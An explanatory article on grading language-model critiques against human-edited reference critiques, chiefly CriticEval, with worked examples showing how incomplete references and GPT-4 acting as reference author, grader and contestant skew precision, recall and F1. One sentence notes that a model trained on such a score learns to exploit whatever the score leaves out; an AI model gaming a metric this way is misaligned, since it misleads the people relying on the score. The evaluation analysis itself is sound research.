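# Scoring model critiques against human-written reference critiques

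## What it means to grade a critique against a reference

A critique is a free-text assessment of a piece of work that points out its faults and may suggest fixes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can critique essays, computer code, scientific papers and one another's answers. In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons the quality of these critiques matters. A model that finds the flaws in its own answers can revise them, and people can use model critiques to keep some oversight of increasingly capable AI systems.

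One way to measure the quality of a critique is to compare it with a reference critique that people wrote or approved for the same piece of work. Usually another language model, called a reference-guided grader, makes the comparison with the reference critique in its prompt. CriticEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule), works this way.

### A short example

Suppose a school publishes this report:

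> Twenty pupils at our school volunteered to use a new reading app. Over one term their average test score rose from 60 to 66. The app therefore raises reading scores by 10 per cent, and every school should buy it.

A reviewer writes the reference critique. It makes three critique points, meaning three self-contained criticisms that each concern one aspect of the work:

- There is no comparison group, so the pupils might have improved just as much without the app.
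- The pupils volunteered, and volunteers are probably keener than the average pupil.
- Twenty pupils in one school are too few to support advice to every school.

A model then criticises the same report. It writes that pupils usually read better at the end of a term than at the start, so the rise means little without a comparison group. It adds that the report recommends a purchase without mentioning the price.

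The model's point about the comparison group matches the reviewer's, in different words. Its objection to the price is a valid unmatched point, meaning a correct criticism that the reference does not contain. A head teacher might care more about the price than about the volunteers. The model also missed two of the reviewer's three points. What score does its critique deserve?

A grader who looks only at the reference sees one match, two misses and a stray remark, while one who also rereads the report sees that the stray remark is a second sound criticism. This happens because a flawed text can have any number of faults, critics can phrase each one in many ways, and competent readers disagree about which faults matter. Arithmetic homework rarely has this problem because a sum has one right answer.

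It can also be hard to tell whether a single point is true. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Shepherd*, trained a small model to write critiques and had this problem when they asked people to rate them. In one example, an answer blamed the body odour of elderly people on a compound named nonenal, and a critique objected that the compound should be nonanal. The Wikipedia passage printed beside the example mentions one study that points to 2-nonenal and another that could not detect 2-nonenal but did find more nonanal in older people. Even a careful rater with a search engine would struggle to mark that objection right or wrong.

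### Grading only the verdict

Early benchmarks avoided the problem of grading a critique's reasons by scoring only its verdict. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark named CriticBench, with about 3,000 items built from maths word problems, coding tasks and factual questions. The model under test reads a question and an answer, writes an analysis of any flaws, and finishes with a verdict of correct or incorrect. A program can check the verdict by comparing numbers, running the code against unit tests, or looking up the right multiple-choice option.

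One item is about the price per razor when razors come four to a pack at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. The answer under review includes the price of both packs and gives 75 cents a razor. Google's PaLM-2-L wrote a critique that pointed out the free pack, gave the price as 25 cents and ended with the verdict "incorrect". This critique earns the mark, but so would one that overlooked the free pack, objected to the coupon and also ended with "incorrect".

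Luo and colleagues say they disregard the analysis and treat the verdict as a proxy for it, because earlier studies found a strong correlation between sound reasoning steps and correct final answers. The proxy is least reliable where models judge poorly. PaLM-2-L judged code correctly 54.14 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, so most of its correct verdicts on code could have been luck, regardless of the analysis that came before them.

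Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) introduced a second benchmark that is also named *CriticBench*. They score a model's verdicts on whether answers are correct, using precision, recall and F1, terms that have a different meaning below. Here, precision is the share of the answers a model called wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of the wrong answers that it caught. They preferred this approach partly because they considered grading by language models unreliable.

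Grading the verdict is of little use for the school report. Everyone agrees that the report is flawed, so every critic who says so gets full marks, regardless of which flaws they found.

### GPT-4 as an unaided grader

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, score critiques from 1 to 7. It saw the question, the answer and the critique, but no reference critique. A critique earned at least 4 if its verdict on the answer was correct, and 6 or 7 if it also identified the most important errors. People rated critiques on the same scale.

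GPT-4's ratings differed from the human ratings. Alpaca, a small open model, praised nearly every answer. GPT-4 gave Alpaca's critiques 4.69 on average, which on that scale means a mostly correct judgement, while people gave them 2.91. GPT-4 also rated SelFee, another small critic, slightly above Shepherd (5.49 to 5.37), while people rated it clearly below (3.84 to 4.41). The printed human averages do not quite match the per-dataset scores in the same table, but recomputing them changes neither result. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to format, since SelFee tended to offer general suggestions, such as adding more examples, and GPT-4 rewarded these even when the answer already had plenty.

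A more serious failure came from gaps in GPT-4's knowledge. In one case, only Shepherd found the error in an answer. GPT-4 missed it too, so it gave Shepherd's critique a low mark and the other critiques high marks. Without help, a grader can only credit critics for finding errors it can recognise, so a benchmark that relies on it will tend to underrate critics that find errors it misses. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did better when choosing the better of two critiques, and they recommended this method instead of marks.

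Not all later work followed this advice. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score critiques from 1 to 7, with a prompt adapted from Shepherd's. The paper's own critic, UltraCM, averaged 5.92, close to GPT-3.5's 6.17. But GPT-4 had also written the critiques UltraCM was trained on. An appendix acknowledges that the evaluation assumes GPT-4 is fair.

*Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did use comparisons, to evaluate a critic named Auto-J that had also learned from GPT-4's judgements. GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critiques to SelFee's in 94.0 per cent of cases, and people did so in 78.4 per cent. GPT-4 gave Auto-J a higher win rate than people did against all six rival critics. Much of the gap comes from ties, which people called in between 12 and 35 per cent of the comparisons and GPT-4 in no more than 3 per cent. When ties are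 excluded, the two sets of win rates differ by about ten percentage points at most. So the evidence against GPT-4 as an unaided grader is strong for marks on a scale and much weaker for comparisons.

### Adding a reference

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li et al., 2024) proposes a method named MetaCritique. GPT-4 writes a reference answer and a reference critique, then splits both the reference critique and the critique under test into the smallest statements that make sense alone. It then judges whether each statement in the critique under test is factually true, given the question and the reference answer, and whether the critique under test contains or implies each statement in the reference critique.

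GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, and nobody rewrote them. Two postgraduate students approved them, rating their quality at 6.56 out of 7 on average, which is a lower standard than having people write the references.

GPT-4 answered the yes-or-no questions about as well as a person. It agreed with the human labels on the truth of statements in model-written critiques 88 per cent of the time, while a postgraduate who had not produced the labels agreed 86 per cent of the time on a sample. Sun and colleagues also report that MetaCritique's overall score correlated far better with human judgement than an unaided 1-to-7 mark from GPT-4 did (0.886 against 0.390 for model-written critiques, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human judgement came from annotators who answered the same yes-or-no questions about the same statements, against the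 same references, and whose answers went through the same formula. An unaided mark could disagree with that judgement and still be a fair view of the critique. The experiment does show that GPT-4 can do the matching step, at least on question answering, reasoning, entailment and summarisation.

At about the same time, Lan and colleagues cited Shepherd and MetaCritique when they called unaided grading by GPT-4 unreliable. Their solution was also to put a reference critique in the grader's prompt. GPT-4 drafted this critique and human experts corrected it.

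### Two ways to compute a score

The methods differ in what the grader does with the reference. In whole-critique scoring, the grader reads the critique and the reference together and gives one number. CriticEval uses a scale from 1 to 10 and fixes the reference critique at 8, its anchor score, which gives the grader a point of comparison and room to score a better critique higher. The grader would presumably give the critique of the school report less than 8, since the model missed two points. The exact score would depend on whether the grader counts the remark about price as a merit or a digression, and no rule decides that.

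In point matching the grader decides which critique points express the same concern as which reference points, and then counts. A prompt in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the arithmetic, with one count of matches serving both fractions. For the school report there is one match, the model made two points and the reference has three:

- Matched precision = matches ÷ points in the model's critique = 1/2
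- Reference recall = matches ÷ points in the reference = 1/3
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.40

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), so it lies closer to the lower of the two. This lowers the score of a critic that gets perfect precision from a single safe remark, or high recall from fifty scattered ones.

Counting matches requires choices that the formulas don't show. If the model had written only that "the sample is unrepresentative", the grader would have to decide whether this matches the point about volunteers, the point about twenty pupils, or both. If it matches both, one critique point has produced two matches, and a single count can no longer be the numerator of both fractions. Splitting the text into smaller points also changes the denominators.

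MetaCritique also reports an F1, but it computes precision differently. Sun and colleagues check each statement for truth, so a true statement counts even if it doesn't appear in the reference. This is judged precision, the share of a critique's points that are found correct when checked against the work itself. Both of the model's points about the school report are correct, so judged precision is 1, recall stays at 1/3, and F1 is 0.50. If the model had replaced the remark about price with a false one, such as that a rise from 60 to 66 is only 6 per cent, MetaCritique's F1 would fall to 0.40, while the matched F1 would stay at 0.40. Two papers can therefore both report "F1 against a reference critique" but measure different things.

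### Ability or resemblance

The model's 0.40 may measure how well the model finds faults, with the reference standing in for the faults that are really there. Or it may measure how closely the model resembles whoever wrote the reference, including that person's interests, thoroughness and blind spots. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* contains a prompt for each reading. The caption of the point-matching prompt describes the result as similarity with human critiques. Under the other prompt, the grader scores a critique from 0 to 1 for its accuracy about the responses it discusses, without seeing a reference.

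Published scores often don't show whether a critic is good at finding faults or just resembles the writer of the references. When Sun and colleagues ranked five critics with MetaCritique, the human critics had the highest precision, 83 per cent, but came fourth on F1 because they covered only 61 per cent of the statements in the references. Auto-J came first and covered 71 per cent. The human critics may have overlooked faults that Auto-J caught. But GPT-4 wrote the references, which had about seven statements each, while the human critiques had a little over three. Auto-J had also learned to criticise from GPT-4, so a ranking by resemblance to GPT-4 would look much the same.

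Better evidence has to come from outside the reference, most directly from experts who check the unmatched points against the work. If most of those points are wrong or trivial, low matched precision reflects poor criticism. If most are like the remark about price, it mainly reflects a short reference. A test that takes less work is to score one competent reviewer against another. If two good reviewers score 0.40 against each other, a model's 0.40 is not a sign of weakness.

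A critique can also be judged by its effect on the work. Someone revises the work using the critique, and a check that does not involve the reference, such as unit tests for code, determines whether the revision is better. In a version of this test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 revised answers using the higher-scored and the lower-scored of two critiques. GPT-4 and human judges then compared the revisions, and the higher-scored critiques led to better ones. This result supports the ability reading, but it comes from tasks where an answer has few ways to go wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to collect every useful criticism of creative work in one reference, and that their method's recall does not suit such tasks.

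Training a model on the score is a harsher test of the score, because the model will learn to exploit whatever it leaves out. If matching a reference measures critiquing ability, training should also improve the model's critiques according to judges who never see the reference, but if it measures resemblance, matches will increase and those judges will notice little difference.

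## How CriticEval writes, checks and uses its references

CriticEval's marks depend on the quality of its reference critiques. To make these, Lan and colleagues collected questions and had language models answer them. GPT-4-turbo, a version of GPT-4, then drafted critiques of the answers, and people edited the drafts.

### Questions and answers

CriticEval covers nine tasks. Five involve language: translation, summarising, question answering, general chat, and conversations in which the user may want something harmful. Two involve mathematics, and the answering model works in words in one and writes a short program in the other. Two involve code, and the critic sees the results of running it in only one of them.

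For each task, Lan and colleagues took about 100 inputs from the test sets of existing benchmarks. In maths and code, they kept only questions that some 70-billion-parameter models had failed, because easy questions produce few flawed answers to criticise.

Models ranging from the small, open InternLM-7B to GPT-4 answered the questions. GPT-4 proposed a score from 1 to 7 for each answer, and people adjusted it. Lan and colleagues used these scores to choose a low-, a medium- and a high-quality answer to each question. The high-quality answers can still contain errors. One recommends two pieces of music as being from the 1920s, and its reference critique points out that one dates from 1939 and the other is not a recognisable song title. GPT-4 also wrote a fourth answer that is correct or close to ideal, working from the known solution in maths and code. Lan and colleagues left this fourth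 answer out where the critic can see the code's output, since the output would show that the code works.

They then set models four kinds of work on these answers, which they call critique dimensions:

| Dimension | What the model under test does | Reference texts | Check that uses no reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Criticises one answer and scores it | 1,080 | Agreement with the human score |
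| Comparison | Explains which of two answers is better | 900 | Share of pairs in which it prefers the right answer |
| Correction | Rewrites a flawed answer | 500 | Share of maths and code answers that it repairs |
| Meta-feedback | Scores another model's critique | None of its own | Agreement with three human raters |

Lan and colleagues report 3,608 textual critiques, but their breakdown by task contains only 2,480 reference texts. Adding the 1,128 meta-feedback items gives exactly 3,608. Those items are critiques by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Auto-J and UltraCM, which human raters scored without writing anything about them. The main ranking of models is based on the test set, which contains 1,010 of the 2,480 reference texts.

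### Drafts by GPT-4-turbo, edits by people

One item's question is "How do I make escargot?" InternLM-7B's answer was to put the snails in a container under a damp cloth and refrigerate them overnight. According to the reference feedback, this does not answer the question, and a good answer would explain how to clean the snails, which ingredients to use and how to cook them. InternLM-7B's answer gets 2 out of 7. In the reference correction, the cook soaks the snails in salted water, rinses them, and bakes them in garlic butter for about 15 minutes.

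GPT-4-turbo drafted the feedback, corrections and comparisons, and annotators reviewed and revised them. For maths and code, GPT-4-turbo also received the right answer, because Lan and colleagues had found responses in those tasks hard to criticise. Annotators then deleted any direct mention of the supplied solution. The models under test don't receive the answer, so the maths and code references come from a better-informed critic than any of them. In the five language tasks, GPT-4-turbo drafted the references from much the same position as the models under test.

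Lan and colleagues report that annotators' average revision rates were 25.22 per cent for feedback, 34.83 per cent for comparisons and 48.37 per cent for corrections. They do not define the rate, which could be the share of critiques that annotators altered at all or the share of the wording that they altered. It is probably the share of critiques, because Lan and colleagues take the low figure for feedback to mean that annotators were more likely to accept GPT-4's feedback, and people accept or reject a critique as a whole.

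If the rate counts references that annotators left unchanged, about 800 of the 1,080 feedback references are GPT-4-turbo's text word for word, and so are about half of the corrections. If it measures wording instead, annotators kept three-quarters of the feedback text on average. Either way, most of the text came from the model. Lan and colleagues accurately call the references "human-annotated", but a reader could easily take that to mean people wrote them.

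### Why they started from drafts

The first reason for starting from a model's draft was quality. In a trial, annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes missed obvious or severe faults, and Lan and colleagues cite two OpenAI studies with similar findings. GPT-4 makes more false claims than human annotators, but its critiques are more comprehensive, so Lan and colleagues expected a model's draft corrected by a person to be better than a critique by either alone.

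A later comparison gives this some support. Annotators sorted the failures in critiques by people and by GPT-4-turbo into categories. People's failures were more often omissions. Missed errors made up 21.18 per cent of their failures, against 17.99 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's, and missing or poor suggestions made up 24.48 per cent against 18.71. GPT-4-turbo's failures were more often objections to correct content, at 16.37 per cent against 11.36. Lan and colleagues conclude that people make significantly fewer mistakes, but these figures don't show that, because each is a share of that critic's own failures.

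The second reason was money. Shepherd's reference data had cost $8 a sample, and at that price Lan and colleagues estimated that CriticEval would require more than $28,864 and 1,350 hours of work. The dollar figure is $8 times all 3,608 items, including the 1,128 that needed only scores. The 2,480 reference texts alone would have cost about $19,840, which is still a lot for an academic project.

CriticEval's own method is far cheaper. For a new task of about 400 samples, the paper estimates $3.09 for GPT-4's drafts and $303.53 for annotation, or 53.34 hours at $5.69 an hour. Nine such tasks would cost about $2,760. The annotation time comes to about eight minutes per sample, or two minutes per person if the three annotators and a supervisor assumed in the estimate share the work equally. In two minutes a careful reader can read a question, an answer and a draft critique and strike out something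 false, but has very little time to look for faults the draft missed.

The CriticEval team also considered drafting with several models, which would have made the references less dependent on GPT-4. In preliminary studies, the other models' drafts were much worse, and the team expected the extra errors to make the annotators' job harder.

### What the checks can catch

Lan and colleagues recruited annotators from a crowdsourcing platform and trained them in several rounds. Several people worked on each textual critique, and a supervising annotator combined their versions. The researchers then inspected a 5 per cent sample. If the error rate exceeded a threshold, which the paper does not give, the annotators revised their work until the rate fell below it.

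GPT-4 sometimes invents facts, so CriticEval urged annotators to look things up online when working on question answering and chat. Some benchmark questions have wrong official solutions, so annotators checked the questions and solutions and excluded the faulty ones.

CriticEval reports an average correlation of 0.79 among annotators and describes this as solid agreement. The figure presumably describes scores, since a correlation needs numbers, and it matches the 79.03 out of 100 that the paper gives elsewhere for the average person rating critiques. Two annotators can agree that an answer deserves 3 out of 7 and still both miss the same fault in it.

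These checks are good at finding false statements, such as a wrong date, but missing criticisms are much harder to spot. An inspector would have to criticise the answer afresh and compare the two lists of faults, and the protocol has no such step. The annotators were best placed to add what GPT-4 left out, but Lan and colleagues chose to start from GPT-4's drafts precisely because annotators overlook faults. If GPT-4 and the annotators both missed a fault, a model that later finds it makes a valid point that matches nothing in the reference.

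The escargot correction may contain such a gap. Recipes that begin with live snails normally have the cook boil them before baking, but the reference goes straight from rinsing to the oven. A more striking case appears among the meta-feedback examples. A user asks how to detail a car, which means cleaning it thoroughly, and the answer has the owner remove the fuel tank, take off the doors, dismantle the engine and put everything back together. A model's critique praises this as a comprehensive guide and suggests washing the car first. Three human raters in the same project scored that critique 6, 5 and 4, so none gave it the lowest score even though it missed that the answer was disastrous. This is only indirect evidence about the references, because the raters were scoring a critique and not editing a reference.

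### The grader's instructions

GPT-4 scores each piece of feedback using the question, the answer and the reference. The prompt describes the reference as high-quality and labels it "Score of 8". GPT-4 scores comparisons and corrections in nearly the same way. Testing one model on the whole test set costs about $10.

CriticEval gives GPT-4 two instructions under the heading "Very Important Detail". GPT-4 may score above the anchor of 8 if it thinks "the generated feedback is better then [sic] reference feedback". Before giving the score, it must write an "explanation for the generated feedback by comparing it with reference feedback".

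Neither instruction covers points that the reference lacks. The prompt does not require GPT-4 to check such points against the answer, and it has no rule for adding or deducting marks for them. Allowing scores above 8 can reward a critique that covers everything in the reference and adds something good. But a critique that misses two reference points and makes two sound ones of its own may not be better than the reference overall, so GPT-4 has to use its own judgement.

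In one of several cases that Lan and colleagues print, Qwen-72B-Chat, a large open model, wrote a critique of the answer about 1920s music. The critique suggested adding context and examples but did not point out that the songs were from the wrong decade. GPT-4 gave it a score of 2, writing that the suggestion to add context was good but rested on wrong song titles. This seems fair, since the critique missed the main problem.

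In one translation case, two Chinese versions of a sentence about the composer Darius Milhaud both mistranslate "clarinet", one as a flute and the other as a trombone. The reference lists both errors and also notes that the second translation turns a suite into a quartet. InternLM-7B-Chat's critique wrongly accepts the flute and complains that the second translation mishandles the phrase "jazz idioms", a point the reference doesn't mention. GPT-4, the grader, accepted that complaint as correct, so here it did credit a point from outside the reference. But it then faulted the critique for not noticing that the first translation mishandles the same phrase, which the reference doesn't mention either. It also faulted the critique for ignoring the quartet, although the critique had quoted the phrase containing that word as a mistranslation. The final score was 4. When the grader goes beyond the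 reference, it may add credit or invent new requirements, and either way it relies on the unaided judgement that the reference was supposed to replace.

The reference can also change a score greatly. A user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dish, and the answer listed chopped vegetables over and over. The critique was one true sentence saying that the recipe was not provided. GPT-4 gave it 8 without a reference and 2 with one. Lan and colleagues regard the lower score as more reasonable, and a one-line critique certainly gives the answering model little help in revising its answer. But the reference is less thorough than its four numbered objections suggest, because the first two both amount to the dish not being koldskål and the last two both concern the repeated ingredients. A grader that counts headings will count three missed faults, although the critique found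 the most important fault and missed about two (the repetition and the lack of any instructions).

The grader does not seem to reward padding. Lan and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's score and the average length of its critiques, counted in distinct tokens, across the models they tested. They attribute this to the concise references. The comparison uses averages for whole models, so it cannot show how adding one sound point to a critique would change that critique's score.

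### The scores of 2024

Lan and colleagues tested 35 models, all from 2023 and early 2024. The table gives GPT-4's marks for critiques by some of them, along with marks for critiques that people wrote from scratch. The overall figure is the mean of the other three, and for the human critiques it was calculated from the published scores.

| Critic | Feedback | Correction | Comparison | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
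| Reference (fixed) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 7.69 | 7.89 | 7.81 |
| Claude-instant-1 | 5.88 | 7.72 | 5.76 | 6.45 |
| InternLM2-20B | 6.03 | 7.48 | 5.10 | 6.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 7.55 | 4.92 | 5.89 |
| People, from scratch | 5.61 | 6.63 | 5.22 | 5.82 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 4.12 | 7.11 | 3.95 | 5.06 |

Lan and colleagues highlighted the strength of open models because InternLM2-20B had overtaken GPT-3.5-turbo. InternLM2 comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of them work. They also noted that GPT-4-turbo scored slightly below their human-annotated critiques, at 7.81 against 8. But those critiques are edited GPT-4-turbo drafts, and Lan and colleagues chose the score of 8 themselves, so the gap is weak evidence of how the model compares with people.

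The anchor is not a ceiling. Two Chinese commercial models, Qwen-Max and GLM-4, averaged 8.21 and 8.10 on corrections.

### GPT-4 as author, grader and contestant

GPT-4 drafted CriticEval's reference critiques, grades critiques against them, and ranks first among the critics. It also proposed the first quality scores for the answers and wrote the correct answers. The references were supposed to make up for GPT-4 being unreliable as a judge without them, but GPT-4 wrote most of their text. If the score rewards resemblance to GPT-4, GPT-4 would come first even if other critics were just as good.

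Two results point that way. The first is that human critiques were marked just below GPT-3.5-turbo's. Lan and colleagues attribute this to brief, general comments and gaps in the annotators' knowledge, and they take it as support for using GPT-4's drafts. The result isn't enough to support that, because a person who noticed different faults from GPT-4 would also score badly. On the checks that use no reference text, the same people did better than GPT-4-turbo. They agreed more closely with the human quality scores (67.69 against 63.54), chose the better of two answers more often (60.67 per cent against 57.33), and repaired more of the maths and code (75.69 per cent against 69.67). The repair figure is the clearest evidence, since known answers and test cases decide it, but it comes from different tasks from the marks for written corrections. People may really write thinner critiques than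 GPT-4 while understanding the answers at least as well, or their critiques may simply differ from GPT-4's, and the marks don't show which.

The other result is that GPT-4-turbo's feedback scored higher in tasks where GPT-4 had drafted the references without an answer key. It averaged 8.09 in the five language tasks, which had no key, and 7.53 in maths and code, which did. The language average was slightly above the reference, and the highest marks were in chat (8.54) and question answering (8.24). Lan and colleagues give these two tasks as examples of open-ended work where annotators are "inevitably influenced" by GPT-4's drafts, and they admit that the references may be worse for it. GPT-4 therefore rated its own raw feedback above the edited references in those tasks. Either the editing added little there or the grader could not recognise what it added.

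Some evidence goes against the suspicion that the grader simply favours text from its own family. When the answer under review was correct, GPT-4-turbo's feedback averaged only 6.07, and GLM-4, Qwen-Max, Claude-instant and ErnieBot Pro all scored higher. The grader probably marked GPT-4-turbo down for inventing faults in sound answers. Training on GPT-4's critiques did not earn high marks either. Auto-J and UltraCM, both trained that way, scored 4.21 and 4.12 for feedback, against 3.70 for a general chat model of the same size. TigerScore, also trained that way, scored 3.31. GPT-4-turbo also repaired more maths and code than any other model in the test.

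The size of GPT-4-turbo's lead on feedback is harder to trust. GPT-4 marked GPT-4-turbo's feedback at 7.84, GLM-4's at 7.49 and ErnieBot Pro's at 6.31. GLM-4 agreed most with the human quality scores (69.35), followed by ErnieBot Pro (64.59) and GPT-4-turbo (63.54), even though GPT-4 had originally proposed those scores. The two orders need not match, because scoring an answer and explaining its faults are different skills. GPT-4-turbo was probably among the best critics of its time, but its 1.5-point lead over ErnieBot Pro on written feedback is larger than the other measures would suggest.

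The paper doesn't report results from grading the same critiques with a model from another family, or against references drafted by such a model. Either test would help to settle the question.

### The failure categories

Annotators also sorted what was wrong with model critiques. Lan and colleagues use eleven categories, plus "other":

| Code | Failure | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Misses some errors | Feedback, comparison |
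| E2 | Makes no suggestions, or poor ones | Feedback, comparison |
| E3 | Treats correct content as wrong | Feedback, comparison |
| E4 | Contains errors of its own | Feedback, comparison |
| E5 | Correct but complex | Feedback, comparison |
| E6 | Wordy, repetitive or irrelevant | Feedback, comparison |
| E7 | Lacks effective analysis between the two answers | Comparison |
| E8 | Prefers the wrong answer | Comparison |
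| E9 | Does not follow the feedback well | Correction |
| E10 | Improves the answer but falls short of the reference | Correction |
| E11 | Introduces errors in the revision | Correction |

The most common failures were E1 and E2 in feedback, E7 in comparisons and E10 in corrections. GPT-4 usually gave lower scores to critiques that missed errors or suggestions, or that made inaccurate claims (E3, E4 and E8).

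None of the categories covers a valid point that the reference lacks. This is partly reasonable, since a valid point is not a failure, but it leaves unclear how annotators handled such points. Lan and colleagues do not say whether annotators had the reference beside them when they sorted feedback, although E10 makes sense only if they had it for corrections. An annotator who checked every claim against the answer would find nothing wrong with a valid extra point and would leave it out of the tally, while one who trusted the reference would have to put it in one of the failure categories.

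An objection that is missing from the reference fits naturally under E3. InternLM-7B-Chat's complaint about "jazz idioms" could go there, since the reference contains no criticism of that phrase. A remark that seems beside the point, such as the model's objection about the price in the school report, fits naturally under E6. A critic who found problems missing from the reference would then look careless or long-winded.

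This also affects the comparison between GPT-4-turbo and people. E3 made up 16.37 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's failures in feedback, and some of those may be real faults that the annotators did not recognise. This is speculation, and the tally can't confirm it. A twelfth category for sound points absent from the reference would have taken little work to add and would have shown how often the references fall short.

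### Replacing the references

Lan and colleagues planned to improve the references by replacing them with critiques from newer models, such as Claude 3, "if and only if" those were better. They do not say who would judge this. If the test were a mark above 8 from GPT-4, the same grader would score each new critique alongside the old reference, and the cases above show that it treats new points unevenly.

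Replacing a reference can also lose points that merging would keep. Suppose the old reference for the school report mentions the missing comparison group and the volunteers, and a newer model's critique mentions the comparison group, the price and the small sample. The newer critique is arguably better, but using it instead would lose the point about the volunteers. Adding its new points to the old list, after someone had checked them, would keep the points from both.

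There is no sign that the replacement has happened. Lan and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2024, last revised it in October 2024 and presented it that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. On their project page, they link to what they call the newest leaderboards but mention no second version or new references. The notes on OpenCompass' *CriticEval Objective Leaderboard* cite a section of the paper for the method behind the overall scores, but in the October 2024 version that section covers how the references were written, so the notes probably predate that version. According to the notes, models unsuited to some dimensions, such as Auto-J, get an overall score averaged over the rest, so two overall scores on the leaderboard may not cover the same dimensions.

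## What an incomplete reference does to a score

CriticEval's references probably leave out some valid points, and nobody knows how many. But simple arithmetic is enough to work out how omissions affect a score based on point matching.

Let V be the set of all valid points about a piece of work, R the points in the reference, and G the points in the model's critique. Assume for now that every reference point is valid (R ⊆ V). Assume also that the grader makes no mistakes and pairs each critique point with at most one reference point. Benchmarks differ on the pairing rule. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), which tests code review, requires one-to-one matching. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, train a model to review machine-learning papers and let one critique point match several reference points.

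A point in G may be in the reference, or valid but absent from it, or wrong. Only judged precision credits the valid points that are absent, so:

- Judged precision − matched precision = (valid points in G outside R) ÷ (all points in G)

In the school report example, the remark about the price accounts for the whole difference.

Under these assumptions, matched precision is only a lower bound on judged precision, so a critic with a matched precision of 0.25 could have a judged precision anywhere from 0.25 to 1. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), for example, uses 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of work and counts every finding that matches no planted error as a false positive, even a correct report of a defect that was already there. A reviewer that finds the planted errors and the older defects therefore gets a lower precision than one that finds only the planted errors.

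### Random gaps

Suppose the reference is a random sample of V and holds a fraction c of it. Each valid point in the critique then has a probability c of being in the reference, so:

- Expected matched precision = c × judged precision

If the reference contains a random quarter of the valid points, a critic whose points are all valid will average a matched precision of 0.25, and a critic with half its points valid will average 0.125. Random gaps lower every critic's matched precision by the same factor, so the ranking on precision stays the same.

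Recall does better still. The gaps reduce the number of matches and the number of reference points by the same factor, which cancels:

- Expected reference recall = (c × valid points in G) ÷ (c × points in V) = share of V that the critique covers

If a reference lists a random sample of the flaws, recall measured against it can be far off on one item, but it isn't systematically too high or too low.

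F1 can rank critiques in the wrong order even when the gaps in the reference are random. With one-to-one matching, F1 simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the combined length of the critique and the reference. A shorter reference reduces the number of matches but not the length of the critique, so that length counts for more. Suppose V has 20 points and the reference is a random five of them. One critic writes 16 points, half of them valid, and a cautious critic writes four, all valid. Against V, the longer critique has the higher F1, 0.44 to 0.33. Against the reference, the longer critique should get two matches on average and the cautious critique one, which reverses the order, with average F1 scores of 0.19 and 0.22. As the reference gets shorter, F1 approaches twice the matched precision, and recall hardly matters.

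These are averages, and the score on a single item with five reference points is noisy. A critic that makes eight of the 20 valid points will match exactly two of the five in only 40 per cent of random references, and one or none in 31 per cent. A benchmark with hundreds of items averages out most of this noise.

### When a critic resembles the author of the reference

Reviewers notice faults in the areas they know about and write down the ones they care about, so the faults they list aren't a random sample. Some critics will share those habits more than others.

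Suppose again that V has 20 points and the reference has five of them. Critics A and B each write eight points. All of A's are valid, and two are in the reference. Only four of B's are valid, but all four are in the reference.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched precision | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Judged precision | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Recall of the reference | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Recall of V | 0.40 | 0.20 |
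| F1 against the reference | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| F1 against V | 0.57 | 0.29 |

B scores twice as high as A against the reference but half as high against V. Two of A's eight valid points are in the reference, which is what we would expect if the reference's gaps were random, so A's recall is correct. All four of B's valid points are in the reference, and the chance of that would be about one in a thousand if the five reference points had been picked at random from V. B must have something in common with whoever wrote the reference. It might have learned from that reviewer's earlier reviews, or it might be the model that drafted the reference.

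A critic's matched precision is its judged precision multiplied by the share of its valid points that are in the reference. If the reference's gaps were random, that share would be the same for every critic on average. Here B's share is four times A's, so B has higher matched precision despite its lower judged precision. Unlike noise, this error doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows, because B will resemble the same author on other items too.

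The reviewer may have written down the five most serious faults and left out 15 quibbles. Matching the reference would then be a sign of good judgement, and a tally that counts every valid point equally would undervalue B. If each reference point is worth w and every other valid point is worth 1, A's points are worth 2w + 6 and B's are worth 4w. B scores higher only if w is more than 3, even before any deduction for its four wrong points. Checking whether the reviewer's choices were that good requires examining the work itself. Ryu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting only sound points that raise at least a moderate concern about one of the paper's main claims.

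### Wrong points in the reference

A reference can also contain mistakes, and a critic that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. The difference between the two precisions then has another term:

- Judged precision − matched precision = (valid points in G outside R − wrong points in G inside R) ÷ (all points in G)

A reference with large gaps and many mistakes can still produce a small difference, because the two errors shift the score in opposite directions.

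Suppose the reviewer in the example misread the work once and B misread it the same way. The reference now has six points and B matches five, which raises B's F1 from 0.62 to 0.71. A's falls from 0.31 to 0.29 because A didn't make the mistake. A critic that named all 20 valid points and made no mistakes would have a recall of only 5/6. Shared mistakes are most likely when the critic and the reviewer learned from the same source, as when one model drafts the references and related models are scored against them.

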